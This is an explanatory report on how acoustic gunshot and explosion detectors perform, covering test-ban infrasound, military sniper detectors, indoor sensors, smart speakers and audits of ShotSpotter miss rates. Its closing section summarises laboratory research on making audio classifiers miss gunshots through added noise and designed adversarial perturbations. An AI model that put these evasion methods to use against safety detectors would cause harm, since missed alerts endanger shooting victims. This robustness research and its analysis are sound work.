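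The five stations together placed the explosion 56 kilometres from the harbour. Using only the three clearest recordings reduced the error to 44 kilometres. That accuracy is good for such distances but useless for sending an ambulance.

Other instruments did better because they were closer. Seismometers on Cyprus, 200 to 300 kilometres away, recorded the ground shaking caused by the airborne sound, and the sound's arrival times gave a position 4.8 kilometres from the harbour. Seabed sensors picked up a wave that travelled through the water. Satellite radar images from before and after the explosion showed where buildings had changed.

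The researchers then used these data to estimate the size of the explosion in kilotons of TNT:

| Data | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Seismic waves within 400 km, matched to a model | 1.08 kt |
| Seismic magnitude from distant stations | 0.13 to 0.34 kt, a lower bound |
| Infrasound from three stations, two main formulas | 0.22 to 1.47 kt |
| Damage in satellite radar images | 0.8 to 1.1 kt |

The second method gives low values because its formulas assume an underground explosion, and a blast at the surface puts much less energy into the ground. Relying on a single method could have produced a badly wrong estimate of the explosion. For the monitoring system, a miss at one station matters little as long as enough other instruments record the event. Beirut was also an easy case because the time and place were already known.

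### Counting shots at a police range

Range operators also need detectors to show that they comply with noise limits. The Norwegian police special forces train near Oslo, where planning rules allow 1,250 outdoor explosive charges and, as Nordby, Nemazi and Rieber (2021) interpret them, two million gunshots a year. In *Automatic Detection of Noise Events at Shooting Range Using Machine Learning*, they tested whether software could count the explosions and gunshots.

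The researchers recorded 510 shots and explosions and mixed them with background noise to make 10,000 clips of 20 seconds each. A small neural network received a spectrogram from a single sensor in the middle of the site. They kept the spectrogram coarse so that nobody could recover speech from it. In the test, 95.5% of the network's detections were correct, but it found only 69.6% of the events. In one example, a different model they tried merged several gunshots into one event.

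A recall of 70% would be poor for a police alert, but it may be enough for a logbook. If the network missed each shot independently with a probability of 0.3, it would overlook a whole session of ten shots about six times in a million. Real misses are not fully independent, but most training sessions are also much longer than ten shots. For counting individual shots, the researchers wanted an error of no more than 10%, which the network did not achieve. They suspect that some of the apparent misses came from labels that continued after the bang had ended.

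### Finding a sniper from two sounds

In 2003 American soldiers in noisy vehicles in Iraq often learned they were under fire only when someone was hit. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, asked BBN Technologies for a quick solution, and BBN had the first prototype of its Boomerang detector ready in 65 days. In 2008 the army ordered 8,131 units for $73.8 million, or about $9,000 each, including spares and training.

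Boomerang has seven small microphones on a mast at the back of the vehicle. Within a second of a shot being detected, a voice announces its direction, such as "Shot, 6 o'clock", and a light shows it on a clock face. The display also gives the shooter's distance and height. No reviewer checks the result first, since the crew must take cover at once.

Boomerang uses both the shock wave of a supersonic bullet and the muzzle blast, which comes from the gun itself. The shock wave arrives first, but it comes from a point on the bullet's path, so someone who instinctively follows its direction looks away from the shooter, as Acoustics Today explains.

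The delay between them gives the distance. If the bullet flies close to the sensor at a steady speed V, it covers the distance R in a time of R/V, while the blast needs R/c. Subtracting one from the other and solving for R gives

R = c · Δt / (1 − 1/M)

where Δt is the delay and M is the bullet's Mach number. With a bullet at 900 metres per second and a delay of half a second, R is about 277 metres. If the bullet actually flew at 686 metres per second, the same delay would mean 343 metres. A detector that uses this formula therefore needs a reasonable estimate of the bullet's speed, and real bullets also slow down in flight.

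BBN states that Boomerang gives fewer than one false alarm per thousand hours at vehicle speeds below 80 kilometres per hour, but this figure does not measure how many shots it misses. Better public evidence exists for another military sensor, which a NATO research group tested and Solomon, Wang and Häge (2015) describe in *Battlefield Acoustic Sensing, Multimodal Sensing, and Networked Sensing*. This sensor measures the movement of air across two heated platinum strips instead of comparing signals from several microphones. The air cools one strip more than the other, which reveals the direction of the sound.

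In a mock mountain village in New Mexico, the sensor detected every round of two calibres from about 500 metres, with no false alarms. The average error in direction was 1.6 degrees for one calibre and 0.94 degrees for the other. In a German trial that used the delay formula, the average error in position ranged from 4 to 19 metres, depending on where the shooter stood.

It did much worse on a vehicle. In a 2014 test in Arizona, two sensors on the roof and one on the ground correctly located an average of 47% of shots while the vehicle was parked with its engine off. With the engine running, the roof sensors located an average of 27%. When the vehicle drove at about 32 kilometres per hour, they picked up one of the two sounds for a few shots but never both, so they could not locate any.

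The loudest weapon in the Arizona test was especially hard to classify. The sensors detected its pulses, but the software labelled many muzzle blasts as shock waves, and echoes added pulses that matched neither. A city network would not fail in this way because it does not depend on telling the two sounds apart, but its human reviewers could mistake the shot for a firework. The vehicle sensors had no human reviewer.

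Boomerang has also had a civilian use. After the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, security staff placed stationary units near the start and finish lines of the 2014 race.

### Adding the flash

FireFly is a small battlefield detector that the US Army developed with its research laboratory and several companies, and sent to Afghanistan in 2012. It can classify threats as small arms, heavy machine guns, or rockets, artillery and mortars. The sensors cost about $45,000 each, and the army considered them cheap enough to throw away if they failed.

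Accounts differ on what FireFly contains. The U.S. Army's *Serenity payload detects hostile fire* describes FireFly as the acoustic sensor in a larger system, Serenity, which adds a ring of cameras. Other descriptions include an optical sensor in FireFly. Fox News' *Army tests new acoustic threat detection system* reports that Serenity builds on FireFly's technology and has six microphones.

The flash solves the problem of distance. Light arrives almost instantly, so a single installation can calculate

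r = c · (t_bang − t_flash)

A bang that arrives 3.5 seconds after the flash comes from about 1,200 metres away. The cameras also give a precise bearing. Unlike Boomerang's calculation, this method doesn't depend on the bullet's speed, and it also works for explosions. Serenity's programme manager described it in *Hostile Fire Detector System Descends to Earth for Ground Ops* (2016) and said it reduced false alarms, but this is weak evidence because it comes from the maker.

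The US Army awarded a five-year, $19.4 million contract in 2024 for Serenity systems in Africa. The maker claims in ASDNews' *Logos Technologies Awarded $19.4M by US Army for Hostile Fire Detection Systems* (2024) that Serenity can detect heavy weapons and explosions up to 10 kilometres away. At that distance, the bang arrives 29 seconds after the flash, and the system has to match the two.

FireFly has also moved into police work. *Department of Justice uses Army equipment to locate shooters* (Maneice, 2016) reports that a Colorado task force and ATF, the federal firearms agency, tested it for an initiative called the Crime Gun Intelligence Center. Phoenix buys its FireFLY system from Crime Gun Intelligence Technologies. The names strongly suggest a common origin, though the two systems may now differ considerably.

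### Inside buildings

Gunshots are difficult to identify by sound in a corridor because hard walls return strong echoes within milliseconds, and door slams or falling furniture produce sharp bangs nearby. Many indoor detectors therefore pair the microphone with an infrared sensor that detects the gun's flash. At 10 metres, the bang arrives about 0.03 seconds after the flash, so the software can check whether both came from the same shot.

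Suppose the sound classifier mistakes one door slam in 50 for a shot, and the infrared sensor happens to give a false signal during one slam in 1,000. If the detector requires both signals, only one slam in 50,000 causes a false alarm, but the detector also misses more real shots. If each sensor independently registers 95% of shots, both register about 90% of them. Accepting either signal would raise the detection rate to 99.75% but would cause many more false alarms.

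Manufacturers of indoor detectors have a strong reason to avoid false alarms, because an alert can automatically lock doors, warn everyone inside, show the shooter's position on a floor plan and call the police, depending on how the owner sets it up. A mistaken lockdown in a school can frighten hundreds of children. But waiting for a reviewer to check the alert could use up the seconds in which people might still get behind a locked door. The infrared sensor does part of the reviewer's job by rejecting bangs that are not gunfire.

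Infrared sensors need a view of the flash or its reflection, so a building needs many of them. If an owner covers only the entrance and main corridors, the other rooms have no detector. Some products use sound alone and others combine it with infrared, and test results for one type do not apply to the other.

### Smart speakers at home

Home devices mostly detect sounds other than gunfire and explosions. Amazon and Google have both offered alerts for breaking glass and for the beeping of smoke and carbon monoxide alarms. When the speaker recognises one of these sounds, the owner gets a message on their phone. Neither company has marketed this as gunshot detection.

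Amazon introduced the alerts in a free service, Alexa Guard, and moved them to a paid plan, Alexa Emergency Assist, in 2023. Google included its alerts in the Nest Aware subscription, which Google Home Premium replaced in October 2025. Apple's HomePod has recognised smoke and carbon monoxide alarms since 2023, but not breaking glass. These companies change their plans often, so an owner in late 2026 should check that their speaker still has the feature and that it is switched on.

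A smoke alarm is easier for a smart speaker to detect than a gunshot, because it repeats a fixed pattern until somebody silences it. A speaker that misses the first few beeps can still recognise the next ones, but it has only one chance to detect a breaking window. In a fire, the speaker is a backup, because the smoke alarm itself still wakes anybody at home. If nobody is home and the speaker misses the sound, the owner may not learn of the fire or burglary until hours later.

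| System | Sensors | Number | Human review before the alert | Automatic action | Who bears the cost of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City network | Microphones | Many across a neighbourhood | Usually | Alert to police | Victims and residents |
| UTAMS | Microphones | Typically four arrays of four | No | Position on a map; can point a camera | Soldiers on the base |
| Test-ban monitoring | Microbarometers, seismic and other sensors | 60 infrasound stations planned | Yes, for the final list | Draft list of events | States that rely on the treaty |
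| Range monitoring | Microphone | One in the Norwegian test | No | Entry in a log | Neighbours |
| Boomerang | Microphones | Seven on one vehicle | No | Spoken and visual warning | The vehicle's crew |
| FireFly with Serenity | Microphones and cameras | Six microphones and a ring of cameras | No, but operators can check video | Position of the weapon | Soldiers nearby |
| Indoor detector | Microphones, often with infrared | One or more per covered area | Often none | Warning, locked doors or emergency call | People in the building |
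| Smart speaker | Built-in microphones | One or a few per home | Usually none | Message to a phone | Residents |

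## How much gunfire do city networks miss when nobody is attacking them?

Nobody knows exactly, because no city has a complete list of its gunfire. The most useful public count comes from Chicago, where ShotSpotter sent no alert for about 30% of outdoor shootings with a victim in 2023 and 2024. The company and the Chicago police have said that the system detects more than 97% of gunfire. Both figures come from ordinary use, with no sign of deliberate interference. Much of the gap between them comes from differences in how people count misses.

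### Misses that nobody reports

Police learn of a miss only when a caller, a patrol or a hospital reports the shooting, so many misses never enter the records. Suppose a city has 1,000 shootings in a year and its network reports 850 of them. Police learn about only 40 of the 150 misses. The city would then overestimate its network's recall:

measured recall = 850 / (850 + 40) = 95.5%

true recall = 850 / 1,000 = 85%

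If D is the number of detected shootings, M the number of misses and k the share of misses that police learn about, then

measured recall = D / (D + k · M)

In the example, k is 27%. As k falls towards zero, measured recall rises towards 100%, however many shootings the network misses.

For gunfire in general, k is probably low. SoundThinking (2024), citing a 2018 New York police report, states that 75 to 80% of incidents with shots fired go unreported to 911. Mazerolle, Watkins and colleagues (1999) similarly estimate in *Random Gunfire Problems and Gunshot Detection Systems* that residents reported 23% of random gunfire. That matches a calculation from a two-month Dallas trial of a rival detector, SECURES, in which police received 188 alerts and 49 calls from residents. If the detector caught 88% of gunfire, as its maker claimed, there were about 214 incidents, and 49 is 23% of 214. But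 any false alarms among the 188 alerts would make residents seem less likely to report gunfire than they were.

Shootings with a victim are much harder to overlook. Type Investigations (2024) obtained records of 498 gunshot victims whom Chicago police had aided after a ShotSpotter alert, and only 30 of those cases had no 911 call. South Side Weekly (2024) obtained a police report for a slightly different period, in which a larger share, 103 of 452, had no call. Because most of these shootings also led to a call, they give a fairer estimate of the miss rate than gunfire that hurt nobody.

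### New York's 90% standard

New York has more than 2,000 ShotSpotter sensors over about 90 square miles. When the police department (NYPD) renewed the contract in 2021, it added a standard requiring the system to detect 90% of outdoor gunfire incidents in the covered area and locate them to within 25 metres. The standard excludes guns with suppressors and ammunition of .25 calibre or smaller. If the rate for a borough falls below 90% in at least two months of a quarter, the company must credit the city with two weeks' fees for that borough.

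The exclusions mean that a network can meet the standard and still miss more than 10% of all gunfire. Suppose 150 of a city's 1,000 shootings fall outside the standard and the network detects none of them. If it detects 90% of the other 850, police receive alerts for 765 shootings, or 76.5% of the total.

The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight* (2024) gives the formula behind the standard:

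performance rate = alerts / (alerts + missed incidents + false negatives)

A "missed incident" is a confirmed shooting that the system did not detect, while a "false negative" is a shooting that the system detected but its software or a reviewer rejected. Both are misses in the usual sense. They enter the formula only if police learn about the shooting and tell the company. The formula has no term for alerts that send officers to the wrong place.

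The auditors published the monthly figures for Manhattan in 2022:

| Month | Alerts | Not detected | Detected but rejected | Performance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 102 | 18 | 2 | 84% |
| February | 105 | 25 | 5 | 78% |
| March | 107 | 11 | 4 | 88% |
| April | 149 | 15 | 6 | 88% |
| May | 145 | 10 | 2 | 92% |
| June | 133 | 16 | 5 | 86% |
| July | 95 | 7 | 11 | 84% |
| August | 153 | 12 | 5 | 90% |
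| September | 146 | 14 | 5 | 88% |
| October | 125 | 11 | 2 | 91% |
| November | 115 | 7 | 2 | 93% |
| December | 143 | 10 | 8 | 89% |

Manhattan fell short of the target in eight months of that year, and in 30 of the 41 months from August 2019 to December 2022. The other boroughs met the target in 2022. The company blamed noise, dense buildings and the type of construction in Harlem, and said it had moved and replaced sensors there. In the first half of 2023, all five boroughs were above 90%.

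In 2022, the system is known to have missed 213 shootings in Manhattan. It failed to detect 156 of them, and its software or reviewers rejected the other 57. Perfect classification and review would therefore have prevented only about a quarter of these misses.

### How many alerts were real shootings?

The formula counts a miss only if police confirm the shooting, but it counts every alert as a success, even if officers find nothing. False alarms therefore raise the rate. If the network in the invented city also sent 2,000 alerts for fireworks, its rate would rise from 95.5% to 98.6%.

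The auditors compared the alerts with police records of confirmed shootings. They began with July 2022, the month with the lowest performance rate in that financial year, and September 2022, the most recent month available. Few alerts had led to confirmed shootings, so the auditors added the first six months of 2023.

| Month | Alerts | Confirmed shootings | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | 788 | 161 | 20% |
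| September 2022 | 993 | 169 | 17% |
| January 2023 | 1,115 | 129 | 12% |
| February 2023 | 1,074 | 99 | 9% |
| March 2023 | 1,239 | 104 | 8% |
| April 2023 | 1,127 | 144 | 13% |
| May 2023 | 1,041 | 127 | 12% |
| June 2023 | 940 | 122 | 13% |

In June 2023, officers confirmed 122 of the 940 alerts (13%) as shootings and dismissed 47 as unfounded, for example because the sound came from firecrackers. They could not establish what had caused the other 771. The contract rate was above 90% in the same month. Both figures can be correct because the contract rate depends on known misses, while the audit's 13% depends on what officers found after an alert.

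Precision in that month could have been anywhere from 13%, if all 771 unconfirmed alerts were false, to 95%, if all of them were real. The share of alerts that police confirm depends on two things:

share confirmed = precision × share of real shootings where police find evidence

A confirmed share of 13% means a precision of 26% if officers find evidence at half of the real shootings they attend, and 65% if they find it at one in five. The audit did not measure how often they find it.

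A rough estimate can apply the same standard of proof to alerts and misses by counting only confirmed shootings. The highest citywide share of alerts that police confirmed in the sample months was 20%. If that share held for Manhattan in 2022, there were about 304 confirmed shootings with an alert and 213 without one. The system would then have detected 59% of confirmed shootings, compared with 88% under the contract formula. Because the estimate applies a citywide share to one borough, it mainly shows how much the result depends on whether unconfirmed alerts count.

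### The replies

The NYPD objected that its count of confirmed shootings includes only those that officers confirm at the scene. Detectives may find evidence later, but the department does not track how often that changes the result. The department rejected the auditors' advice to evaluate the system thoroughly before renewing the contract, saying that losing ShotSpotter could endanger the public. It agreed to keep following up where the system falls below 90%.

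SoundThinking's chief executive called the audit "gravely flawed and misinformed". He wrote in his letter that officers may find nothing after a real shooting because revolvers do not eject casings, casings may stay in a car, and some people pick them up. Victims and witnesses may also leave or refuse to talk. He attached recordings of alerts that police never confirmed and argued that even an untrained listener could tell they were gunshots. However, the company chose those recordings, and a recording that sounds like gunfire is weaker evidence than a casing.

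The letter also describes New York's 90% standard as stricter than any other customer's. But Chicago's contract required 90%, and another company executive told the Chicago Reader (*Shots in the dark*, 2024) that every customer has a guarantee of 90% or more.

SoundThinking is right that an alert without evidence may still be a real shooting. But if three-quarters of gunfire goes unreported, as the company argues, police probably never learn about many of the shootings the system misses, and those misses can't lower the contract rate.

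Figures from Denver support the company's point about evidence. CBS News reports that from 2020 to June 2026, the system there produced 25,217 alerts, which led to 655 arrests and the recovery of 721 firearms. Officers found casings after 6,672 alerts, or 26%. At least 6,000 of the alerts with casings therefore led to no arrest, so counting every alert without an arrest as false would have been badly wrong. Some guns and shooters leave no casings, so the other 18,545 alerts are probably a mixture of real gunfire and false alarms. A few of the casings may have come from earlier shootings at the same place.

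Chicago's inspector general reported in 2021 that police recovered evidence of a gun-related offence after fewer than 10% of the alerts they answered. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a group that opposes the technology, cites that audit's figures of 152 guns and 244 arrests from 50,176 alerts. Denver's higher rate doesn't prove that its detectors are more precise, because the two cities counted different kinds of evidence and their officers may not have searched equally hard. Neither city's count measures how many shootings the system missed.

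### Test shots

With test shots, researchers know when and where somebody fired, so they can identify the misses. *A Field Evaluation of the ShotSpotter Gunshot Location System* (Mazerolle, Frank and colleagues, 1999) reports a trial of an early version of the system in Redwood City, California, funded by the US National Institute of Justice. Eight rooftop sensors covered a neighbourhood of about one square mile, while New York today averages about 22 sensors per square mile.

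Over two days in June 1997, a police officer fired blanks at 32 randomly chosen locations, some on blocks with recent reports of gunfire and some on blocks without. The dispatchers and the manufacturer's technicians did not know the times or places in advance. The researchers excluded the first event from the results because reporters and camera crews attended it.

The system registered nearly 80% of the other 31 events. With so few events, the true rate could plausibly be between about 60% and 90%. The detection rate ranged from 63% to 90% across the three types of gun. The system automatically located only 14 of the 31 events (45%). Technicians located another 12 by adjusting the software afterwards, which would have been too late for officers on their way to a shooting. The median error for the located events was about 8 metres.

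Several decisions made the test easier:

- The researchers avoided hours with heavy traffic, partly to reduce background noise.
- The police asked for the system to accept a shot from three sensors instead of four.
- At five locations, the researchers replaced the gun that the system was missing most often.
- When a sensor failed, they postponed some of the tests until it worked again.

The researchers thought the results would probably have been the same with the other seven sensors, but did not test this. However, blanks made the test harder because they are quieter than live ammunition. Mazerolle and colleagues expected the system to detect significantly more than 80% of live gunfire.

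The Dallas police did not permit test shots, so the trial there produced no miss rate. The company's own test in Pittsburgh in 2018 used live rounds and many more sensors, and the network detected every incident. That result and the 80% from Redwood City both come from short trials in which people watched the equipment closely, so they are little evidence of how a network performs when a sensor fails and nobody repairs it for weeks.

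### Missed shootings in Chicago

Sensor failures cause misses in ordinary use. In December 2022, somebody fired 55 rounds in Chicago's Back of the Yards neighbourhood and wounded two men, but ShotSpotter sent no alert. It was one of more than forty misses that police reported that month, according to South Side Weekly's *Missed Shots*. In internal emails that the newspaper obtained, company executives blamed sensors that were out of service. They did not know when they could repair the sensors, and they said they could not admit this to city officials.

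Counts of shootings in Chicago give a better idea of how common misses are:

| Source of the count | Period | Shootings included | Share with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police analyst in one district, reported by Chicago Reader | October 2017 to July 2018 | Shootings in which somebody was hit | 47% |
| Type Investigations | January 2023 to August 2024 | Outdoor shootings and reckless discharges | 78% |
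| Type Investigations | January 2023 to August 2024 | Outdoor shootings with a victim | 70% |
| Police spreadsheet, reported by Type Investigations | January 2023 to 1 August 2024 | Fatal and nonfatal shootings | 59% |
| Police analysis, reported by South Side Weekly | A recent 20-month period | Shootings | About 80% |

The earliest count comes from an analyst who began tracking misses when the network reached his district. He found that ShotSpotter detected 63 of 135 shootings in which a bullet hit someone. The contract at the time called for ShotSpotter to detect 80% of unsuppressed outdoor gunfire, but some of these shootings may have happened indoors. The company added microphones after his reports, but the year-to-date detection rate stayed below 50%.

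His notes also show that the system can miss gunfire that its sensors recorded. On 4 December 2017, it captured audio of three shootings but sent no alert for any of them. Either the software or a reviewer must have rejected the sounds, or the network could not locate their source.

For the later period, reporters from Type Investigations and South Side Weekly compared ShotSpotter alerts with police records of more than 5,000 incidents. They left out shootings indoors or in vehicles and used a generous rule that counted an incident as detected if there was any alert within half a mile and one hour. Police received over 70,000 alerts in the same period from an area of about 100 square miles. If those alerts had been spread evenly over that time and area, an unrelated one would have matched a missed shooting about 4 to 7% of the time. Chance matches are probably more common on busy nights,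 so the true detection rate may be slightly lower than the reporters' figure.

The reporters could not exclude guns with suppressors or very small calibres, which the contract did not cover, but they considered both too rare in Chicago's shootings to explain the result. Monthly detection rates ranged from about 70% in July 2023 to nearly 86% in February 2023, and never reached the 90% in the contract.

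Detection was also lower for shootings with a victim than for all incidents together. The company did not explain the difference, but it may come partly from how police learn about gunfire. If nobody is hurt, an alert may be the only reason officers find casings and record a reckless discharge, so police records are more likely to include detected discharges than missed ones. Police usually learn of a victim with or without an alert, so the 70% detection rate for shootings with a victim is the more useful estimate of recall.

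The police department's spreadsheet gives a lower figure, with no alert for 41% of shootings in the covered area. It lists every fatal and nonfatal shooting, so it may include some indoors, where ShotSpotter does not claim to work. The department did not answer questions about the data. It is also unclear why another police analysis found a detection rate of about 80%.

SoundThinking rejects the reporters' conclusion. In a December 2024 statement, its lawyer called the underlying data "highly selective and misleading" and said that police had never found the company in breach of its contract, even though the city had a financial reason to look for a breach.

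That defence depends on how well the police recorded misses. A department report lists 205 misses for 2023, when there were 43,503 alerts. Under New York's formula, those figures would give a rate of 99.5%. Yet the reporters found nearly 500 outdoor shootings that year that had a victim but no alert. By 18 December, the department had also sent the company 575 emails about missed or wrongly located shootings. Ravi Shroff, a statistician at New York University, told South Side Weekly that the official comparison probably underestimates the real number of misses.

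### The 97% claim

The 97% comes from a review that SoundThinking commissioned from Edgeworth Economics, a consulting firm. Edgeworth used SoundThinking's data on errors, which the company had received from police departments, according to the Chicago Reader. Edgeworth did not test the detectors.

The MacArthur Justice Center's *Research Findings* describes the result as "just a tally of customer complaints". The centre, a legal organisation critical of ShotSpotter, says that Chicago police never complain when they answer an alert and find nothing. A review that relies on complaints can therefore see only some errors:

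| Error | Effect on the accuracy rate |
|---|---|
| A miss that police learn about and report | Lowers it |
| A miss that police never learn about | None |
| A false alarm that police report | Lowers it |
| A false alarm after which officers find nothing and report nothing | Raises it, because the alert counts as correct |

The study's funding doesn't make its arithmetic wrong. The larger problem is that the company and the Chicago police have presented the figure as the share of gunfire that the sensors detect. That share is recall, which nobody can calculate from complaints alone. PBS's *Chicago watchdog harshly criticizes ShotSpotter system* reports that an Associated Press investigation found the system can miss live gunfire right under its microphones, an error that complaints may not capture.

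### How misses vary by chance

Even a reliable average miss rate would not show whether a particular miss had an unusual cause. Suppose a police district has ten shootings with victims each month, and the network independently misses each one with a probability of 30%. It will miss an average of three a month, but it will miss five or more in about one month out of seven, even if nothing about the network or the shootings changes.

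The miss rate probably changes over time too. In the analyst's Chicago district, the system detected nine of ten shootings between 19 March and 15 April 2018, but none of the six between 22 May and 11 June. A system with a steady detection rate of 47% would miss six in a row about 2% of the time. The Chicago Reader chose these periods because they were extreme, so chance may explain part of the difference. Broken sensors or new background noise could explain the rest.

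An analyst would need data on about 140 shootings to detect a lasting rise in the miss rate from 30% to 40%. This assumes a test that catches a real rise 80% of the time and gives a false warning 5% of the time. At ten shootings a month, collecting the data would take more than a year.

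## Can a classifier be made to miss a gunshot in the laboratory?

Researchers can make a classifier miss a gunshot in the laboratory, at least when they can alter the recording itself. They run the same clip through the same classifier twice, once clean and once altered, so any change in the output comes from the alteration. Published success rates for hiding a dangerous sound range from about 15% to nearly 100%. Apart from a small field test with Google's Nest devices, the experiments altered files or spectrograms, so no sound had to travel through the air to a microphone.

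### Covering the shot with noise

The simplest method is to add noise, which requires no knowledge of how the classifier works. Dos Santos and Nilizadeh (2021), in *Audio Attacks and Defenses against AED Systems*, trained a convolutional network on 1,000 gunshot clips and 1,000 clips of pumps, fans, valves, music and children playing, with no added noise. In a test on 150 gunshots and 150 other sounds, it labelled 99% correctly. They imagined a burglar who knows nothing about the detector's software and just makes noise. To imitate this, they mixed white noise, a steady hiss with equal energy at all frequencies, into the test clips at eleven levels.

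At the strongest level, accuracy fell to 0.50. That is also the score of a network that labels every clip as harmless, because half the clips are. If a network raises no false alarms in such a balanced test, its recall follows from its accuracy:

recall = 2 × accuracy − 1

An accuracy of 0.50 therefore means a recall of about zero. The precision in the same table, apparently an average over the two classes, is consistent with the network still recognising only one of the 150 gunshots.

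The abstract gives a success rate of "nearly 100%" at a much lower noise level. But the table shows an accuracy of 0.59 at that level, so the network missed about 123 of the 150 gunshots, or 82%. It missed nearly all of them only when the noise was much stronger.

Everyday background noise had less effect. With traffic and conversation mixed into the gunshots, accuracy was still 0.92, but by the same formula the network missed about 24 of the 150 gunshots (16%), compared with at most three when the clips were clean.

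The results were reversed for breaking glass. Everyday noise reduced accuracy to 0.71, while white noise at the level named in the abstract left it at 0.93. How the researchers set the noise level may explain part of this. They scaled the white noise to the loudest instant of each clip, and a gunshot is loud only briefly. If a shot stays at half its peak strength for 30 milliseconds of an otherwise silent three-second clip, hiss at a tenth of the peak has four times the average power of the original clip. Breaking glass lasts longer, so the same rule adds less noise relative to the sound. For everyday noise, the researchers instead fixed the signal-to-noise ratio, which normally compares average power and so leaves the peak of a gunshot well above the noise.

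A second experiment by the same group found a much slower decline. Dos Santos, Kassetty and Nilizadeh (2021), in *Disrupting Audio Event Detection Deep Neural Networks with White Noise*, tested a convolutional network of nearly the same design and a recurrent one, which carries information forward from one moment to the next. They trained both on 1,500 gunshots and tested them on 500 others. The table shows the share of gunshots missed at four of the noise levels used in both experiments. The figures in its second column follow from the accuracy formula.

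| White noise | Dos Santos and Nilizadeh, convolutional | Dos Santos and colleagues, convolutional | Dos Santos and colleagues, recurrent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | At most 2% | 12% | 34% |
| Faint | 68% | 14% | 32% |
| Moderate | 82% | 26% | 20% |
| Strong | 84% | 70% | 17% |
| Very strong | 96% | 100% | 89% |

The two convolutional networks have almost the same layers, but faint noise made one miss 68% of gunshots and barely affected the other, so the training clips and other details of the set-up must matter a great deal. The network with the best score on clean clips was also the most fragile.

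The recurrent network missed fewer gunshots in strong noise than in silence, but only because it labelled far more sounds as gunfire. In a balanced test, the share of other sounds that a network mistakes for gunshots is

false alarm rate = recall × (1 − precision) / precision

This rate rose from about 5% without noise to about 43% in strong noise for the recurrent network, but fell from 12% to 2% for the convolutional network. The same hiss made the recurrent network more likely to report a gunshot and the convolutional network less likely to do so. Dos Santos and colleagues say the recurrent network resisted noise slightly better because of its memory, but its tendency to report gunfire explains at least part of its higher recall.

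### An adversarial weakness or a poorly trained network?

These two experiments measure how well a network performs on a kind of sound that was missing from its training, much as Bajzik and colleagues did when they ran their gunshot detector on a film soundtrack. White noise is not a true adversarial perturbation, because nobody shapes it to mislead a particular classifier.

The results after retraining support this reading. When Dos Santos and Nilizadeh added noisy clips to the training set and repeated the test, accuracy at the strongest noise level rose from 0.50 to 0.997, or one error in 300 clips. With everyday noise, it reached 1.00.

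But these scores may be inflated. In the runs with everyday noise, the researchers added noise only to the gunshots, both in training and in the test. A network could therefore classify every clip correctly by learning that noisy clips are gunshots, without learning to recognise a gunshot. For white noise, the paper describes the training set in two ways. One passage gives 100 noisy clips at each of ten noise levels, for a total of 1,000, which is the number of gunshots in the training set. Another gives 200 at each level, for a total of 2,000, which is the size of the whole set. If only the gunshots were noisy, the network could have used the same shortcut.

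The retrained network scored 0.98 with the faintest noise and 0.997 with the strongest. Noise normally makes recognition harder, so the network may be relying on the noise itself to identify gunshots. But the difference is only about five clips and could be chance. A separate test on noisy recordings without gunshots would show whether the network relies on the noise, but the paper's tables don't report one.

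The original collapse is therefore mostly evidence that the network had never been trained on noise. The shot goes unreported either way, but the distinction between noise and an attack matters to whoever builds the detector. Adding ordinary noisy recordings to the training data can fill the gap, whereas an attacker may be able to find a new adversarial perturbation after every repair. Even with ordinary noise, Gurny and Quinn still described robust gunshot classification as an open problem in June 2026.

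### Changes designed for one network

*Adversarial Attacks in Sound Event Classification* (Subramanian, Benetos and colleagues, 2019) compared noise with changes designed for a specific network. It tested five networks from a public competition on six clips from each of the 41 classes they recognize, which include gunshots. The attacker had full access to each network and succeeded if the network gave any wrong label.

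| Change to the recording | Power compared with the recording | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| White noise | 1/100 | 21% |
| Simple designed change | 1/100 | 31% |
| Two stronger designed changes | About 1/15,000 and 1/40,000 | Over 99% |

The two stronger methods used far less power than the noise and succeeded almost every time. This is an adversarial weakness in the strict sense, because the exact shape of the change matters much more than its loudness. One of them changed the label of every clip on four of the five networks, so it must have made each of those four miss all six gunshots. Six recordings is a small sample, but the result shows that someone with full access to a network can cause a miss with a change that is probably inaudible.

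The new labels made little acoustic sense. One method most often changed the label to "tearing" and the other to "telephone". Subramanian and colleagues found no sign that it is easier to change a sound's label to that of a similar sound. A developer therefore can't find a classifier's weak points just by listening for sounds that people confuse.

When the researchers tried changes designed for one network on the other four, only 0 to 10% still worked. The network that takes raw audio was the hardest to fool this way, and changes designed for three of the spectrogram networks never fooled it. An outsider who practised on a substitute network would therefore have had little success here, even though all five networks were trained on the same dataset.

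The changes were also fragile. In *Robustness of Adversarial Attacks in Sound Event Classification*, Subramanian, Benetos and Sandler (2019) distorted the altered clips in ordinary ways, such as compressing them, adding noise or simulating the echoes of a large hall. With the strongest added noise, 74% of the clips returned to their correct label, 3% kept the attacker's label and 23% received a different wrong label. With the hall echoes, 67% returned to the correct label.

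A gunshot detector still misses the shot if one wrong label replaces another. In this experiment, noise and echoes were the two best remedies for one of the networks, but neither restored the correct label to any gunshot. That result rests on about a dozen altered versions of the same six recordings. It also does not show that the attacker's change was still effective, because the added noise may itself have hidden the shots, as white noise did in the experiments by dos Santos and Nilizadeh.

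### Attackers who receive only the scores

An attacker may not need full access to the classifier. *SirenAttack* (Du, Ji and colleagues, 2019) assumes that the attacker can submit recordings and see the classifier's confidence in each class, but knows nothing about its design or training. The attack program tries many small changes to a recording, keeps those that move the scores in the direction the attacker wants, and builds on them.

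The researchers paired threatening sounds, such as gunshots, sirens and breaking objects, with harmless labels. They tested 150 pairs from each of three sound collections on three fairly simple classifiers. Their program altered the sounds so that the classifiers gave the chosen harmless label for 80 to 93% of the pairs. In the published examples, a classifier labels altered gunshots as a dog barking or children playing. The success rates cover all the threatening sounds, so the rate for gunshots alone could be higher or lower.

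On average, the program took between four and a half and ten minutes per clip, and it could not start without the clip. It could therefore work on archived recordings or files uploaded for checking, but not on a shot that has not yet been fired, because no recording of it exists.

In a master's thesis at the University of Piraeus, *Adversarial attacks and robustness in deep neural networks for sound event detection*, Alexandropoulos (2025) applied similar searches to several newer networks, using two public sound collections. The highest success rate was 76%, with an added sound that had about a third of the recording's power. When the added sound was limited to between 1 and 3% of the recording's power, the attack worked on 40 to 50% of clips for the vulnerable networks and on fewer than 20% for the more robust ones.

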